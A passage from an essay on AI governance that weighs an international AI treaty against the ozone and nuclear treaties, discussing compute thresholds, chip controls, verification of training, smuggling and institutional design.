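An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. One chip can perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, and 10²⁵ operations in the same time would take 10,000 chips. The lowest threshold would cover many university laboratories and small firms, and the highest only a few large companies.

Auditors would also need to know what a dangerous result looks like. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's safety institute, which has said that tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also discuss the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to guide a beginner through making a weapon. Righetti wants experiments clear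 enough to persuade governments to stop a project. Miotti and Wasil would instead require the developer to prove that a model is safe. Because tests usually can't prove either safety or danger, most hard cases would be decided by which side has the burden of proof.

### The conditions that helped the ozone treaty

Supporters of a treaty can point to the Montreal Protocol, but it had unusually favourable conditions, and advanced AI has only some of them.

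A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, perhaps fewer than made CFCs, and the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. But while factories had to manufacture every additional batch of CFCs, anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it almost for free, and several Chinese companies let the public download theirs.

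CFCs soon had good substitutes for most uses, but advanced AI has none. Specialised AI can do some of the same work as a general system, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but people want advanced AI because it can do almost anything, which also makes it dangerous. Amodei answers that companies need only slow down, and that progress "will still seem fast". If so, slowing down would only delay the benefits, which is much better than giving them up. But people would still die because of the delay if AI would have cured their diseases sooner, and Amodei writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

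Whether a country would gain by slowing down alone depends on how dangerous the technology is. The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. For AI, suppose two rivals are developing dangerous systems and each would lose 100 in a disaster. A country loses 5 if it falls behind and gains 5 if it gets ahead. If both halt, each loses 1 because the benefits are delayed. The table shows how much better or worse off one country would be than if both continued, when each programme adds a 2% or an 8% chance of disaster.

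| Risk from each programme | This country's choice | Rival continues | Rival halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Continue | 0 | 7 |
| 2% | Halt | −3 | 3 |
| 8% | Continue | 0 | 13 |
| 8% | Halt | 3 | 15 |

If the risk is 2%, each country does better by continuing whatever its rival does, although both would gain from a joint halt, but at 8% each does better by halting, even alone. Expert estimates differ by far more than this, so a government can find a respectable one to support either course. Governments' behaviour so far suggests that they believe the lower estimates or doubt that halting would remove the risk. Companies face the same pressure. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", as Altman and Brockman put it, and argues for shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

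Threatening to restrict access to advanced chips could press countries to join an AI treaty, probably more strongly than the trade threat that helped bring countries into the ozone treaty. A country without access to advanced chips would lose much more than one that could not import refrigerators. But such a threat can persuade a country to join only if joining ends it, and the United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022 mainly to stay ahead. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. That arrangement exchanges access to chips for money, and meanwhile China is building its own. World trade rules could also discourage negotiators from including trade restrictions in an AI treaty. Cihon and colleagues write that fear of breaking these rules has led negotiators of environmental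 treaties to avoid trade measures.

Compensating poorer countries would be feasible, but it would not achieve what it did under the ozone treaty. That treaty's fund paid China and India to avoid chemicals that they were planning to use more of. Most poor countries are not about to build the most advanced AI. They want access to it, along with trained people and computing power, and providing these could persuade them that a treaty was fair. It would do little to persuade China, which is now one of the two leading developers and does not need the money.

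Negotiators could also copy the ozone treaty's rule that lets countries tighten limits without ratifying each change. Miotti and Wasil want countries to meet at least once a year to review the computing threshold, and the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds every couple of months. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, a threshold has to fall by about two thirds a year to keep covering models with the same performance. The EU's AI Act already lets officials revise its threshold without a new law. Getting governments to accept a rule like the ozone treaty's would be much harder, because it lets a majority bind a country that voted against a change, and the United States and China are unlikely to let other countries decide how powerful their AI may be.

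The remaining condition is a controlled quantity that inspectors can measure, and here the best candidate is the chip.

### Chips as the controlled substance

Researchers quoted by Scholefield and colleagues call computing power "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". A treaty could weight chips by their speed, much as the ozone treaty weights chemicals by the harm they do. An older Nvidia A100 is about 0.3 times as fast in training as an H100, so a country with 10,000 H100s and 20,000 A100s would have the equivalent of 16,000 H100s. Officials could use factory and customs records to add a country's production and imports and subtract its exports.

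The comparison is imperfect because every tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage once it escapes, while a chip can run a hospital's translation service one day and help train a dangerous model the next. A limit on the number of chips would therefore restrict harmless uses too, and a limit on training would require inspectors to know what the chips are doing. Even under a complete freeze on chips, AI would keep improving, because better algorithms would get more out of the same hardware every year. Stein-Perlman nonetheless prefers limits on computing power to limits on perplexity, partly because companies under a perplexity limit could keep accumulating better methods and then jump ahead when the limit ended.

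*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for inspectors to check how a model was trained without watching it happen. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the company would keep a record of the training. Inspectors could later examine a sample of chips and rerun parts of the recorded training to see whether the fingerprints matched. Other inspectors would track where chips go after leaving the factory, because the method fails if a country can hide enough of them.

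Hiding chips is possible. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a smuggling network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in about two months. They would use perhaps 7 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small town, and would not stand out from the air. Secret training also leaves no trace like that of illegal CFC-11, which eventually showed up in air samples taken hundreds of kilometres from the factories. Low thresholds make detection harder, since nobody can find every group of a few dozen chips.

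Inspectors with access to a company may not be free to publish what they find. Anthropic, for example, removed evidence from METR's report, but METR could say so and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Under a treaty, inspectors could similarly report whether a country had kept to the limit without revealing how its models work. But a government would be warier of inspectors from a rival country than Anthropic was of METR, which it had invited in.

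### The nuclear comparison

Private gain and military rivalry are the main reasons to doubt the ozone comparison. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could give them up and keep selling its other products, but Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus described a path for Anthropic to reach a value of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Armies and intelligence agencies also want the best AI available, whereas CFCs offered no comparable military advantage.

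Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison in this respect, and rival governments did limit them. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. In 1972, the two countries froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. Inspectors visited missile bases only under a later treaty, signed in 1987. Negotiators repeatedly limited what they could verify, and stronger limits followed as verification and relations improved. For AI, this approach would favour starting with large data centres, which are hard to hide, and leaving smaller ones for later.

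The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons offers a model for countries without advanced AI. Most countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain could give countries access to chips and advanced models if they agreed not to train dangerous models themselves. It would also preserve the lead of the countries that already have the technology, an inequality that many governments still resent in the nuclear treaty.

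The nuclear record is less encouraging on speed and durability. The first American-Soviet limits on missiles came 23 years after the first Soviet nuclear test, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Fear of nuclear war was also easy to share, since people had seen what happened to Hiroshima. Governments own nuclear weapons and do not make money by selling them to the public, whereas AI companies compete for customers.

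### Whether to start small, build several bodies or avoid a central one

Amodei called the White House accord "a start", and the ozone treaty is the best evidence that a weak start can lead to something strong. But even the treaty's first version was binding, listed the chemicals it covered, set dates and required regular reviews. The accord has no numbers and no procedure for tightening it. The UN's development goals are a better comparison for a voluntary pledge. They had numbers and deadlines, yet in most countries they changed official language more than laws. Starting small is a good strategy for AI if the first agreement includes a measure, even an imperfect one, and a date for revising it.

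Cihon and colleagues suggest that countries could make progress without one comprehensive treaty. Small groups of like-minded governments can move faster, and major powers may accept separate agreements on testing military systems or on liability even if they would refuse a large package. In trade talks, for example, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to agree on 38%. If one of several bodies fails, the others can carry on, whereas the public failure of a single world body could discredit the idea of governing AI internationally.

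Separate bodies can also work against each other, as the ozone treaty and climate policy did over HFCs until 2016. AI companies could move training to whichever country had joined the fewest agreements. Poor countries would struggle to send experts to every meeting. A few overlapping agreements on chips, incidents and testing seem workable, as long as the countries with most of the chips join the agreement that limits training.

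Some people object to central coordination even if it works. A body that could decide who may train the most powerful AI would itself have great power, and companies or governments would try to capture it. OpenAI argues in its own proposal that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Limits could also protect the leading companies from newcomers, or leave the technology to governments that ignore the rules. These dangers are greatest in proposals to give one laboratory the sole right to build the most advanced systems. A treaty that only sets a limit and checks compliance would let several developers compete within it, and would not give the inspectors a superintelligence.
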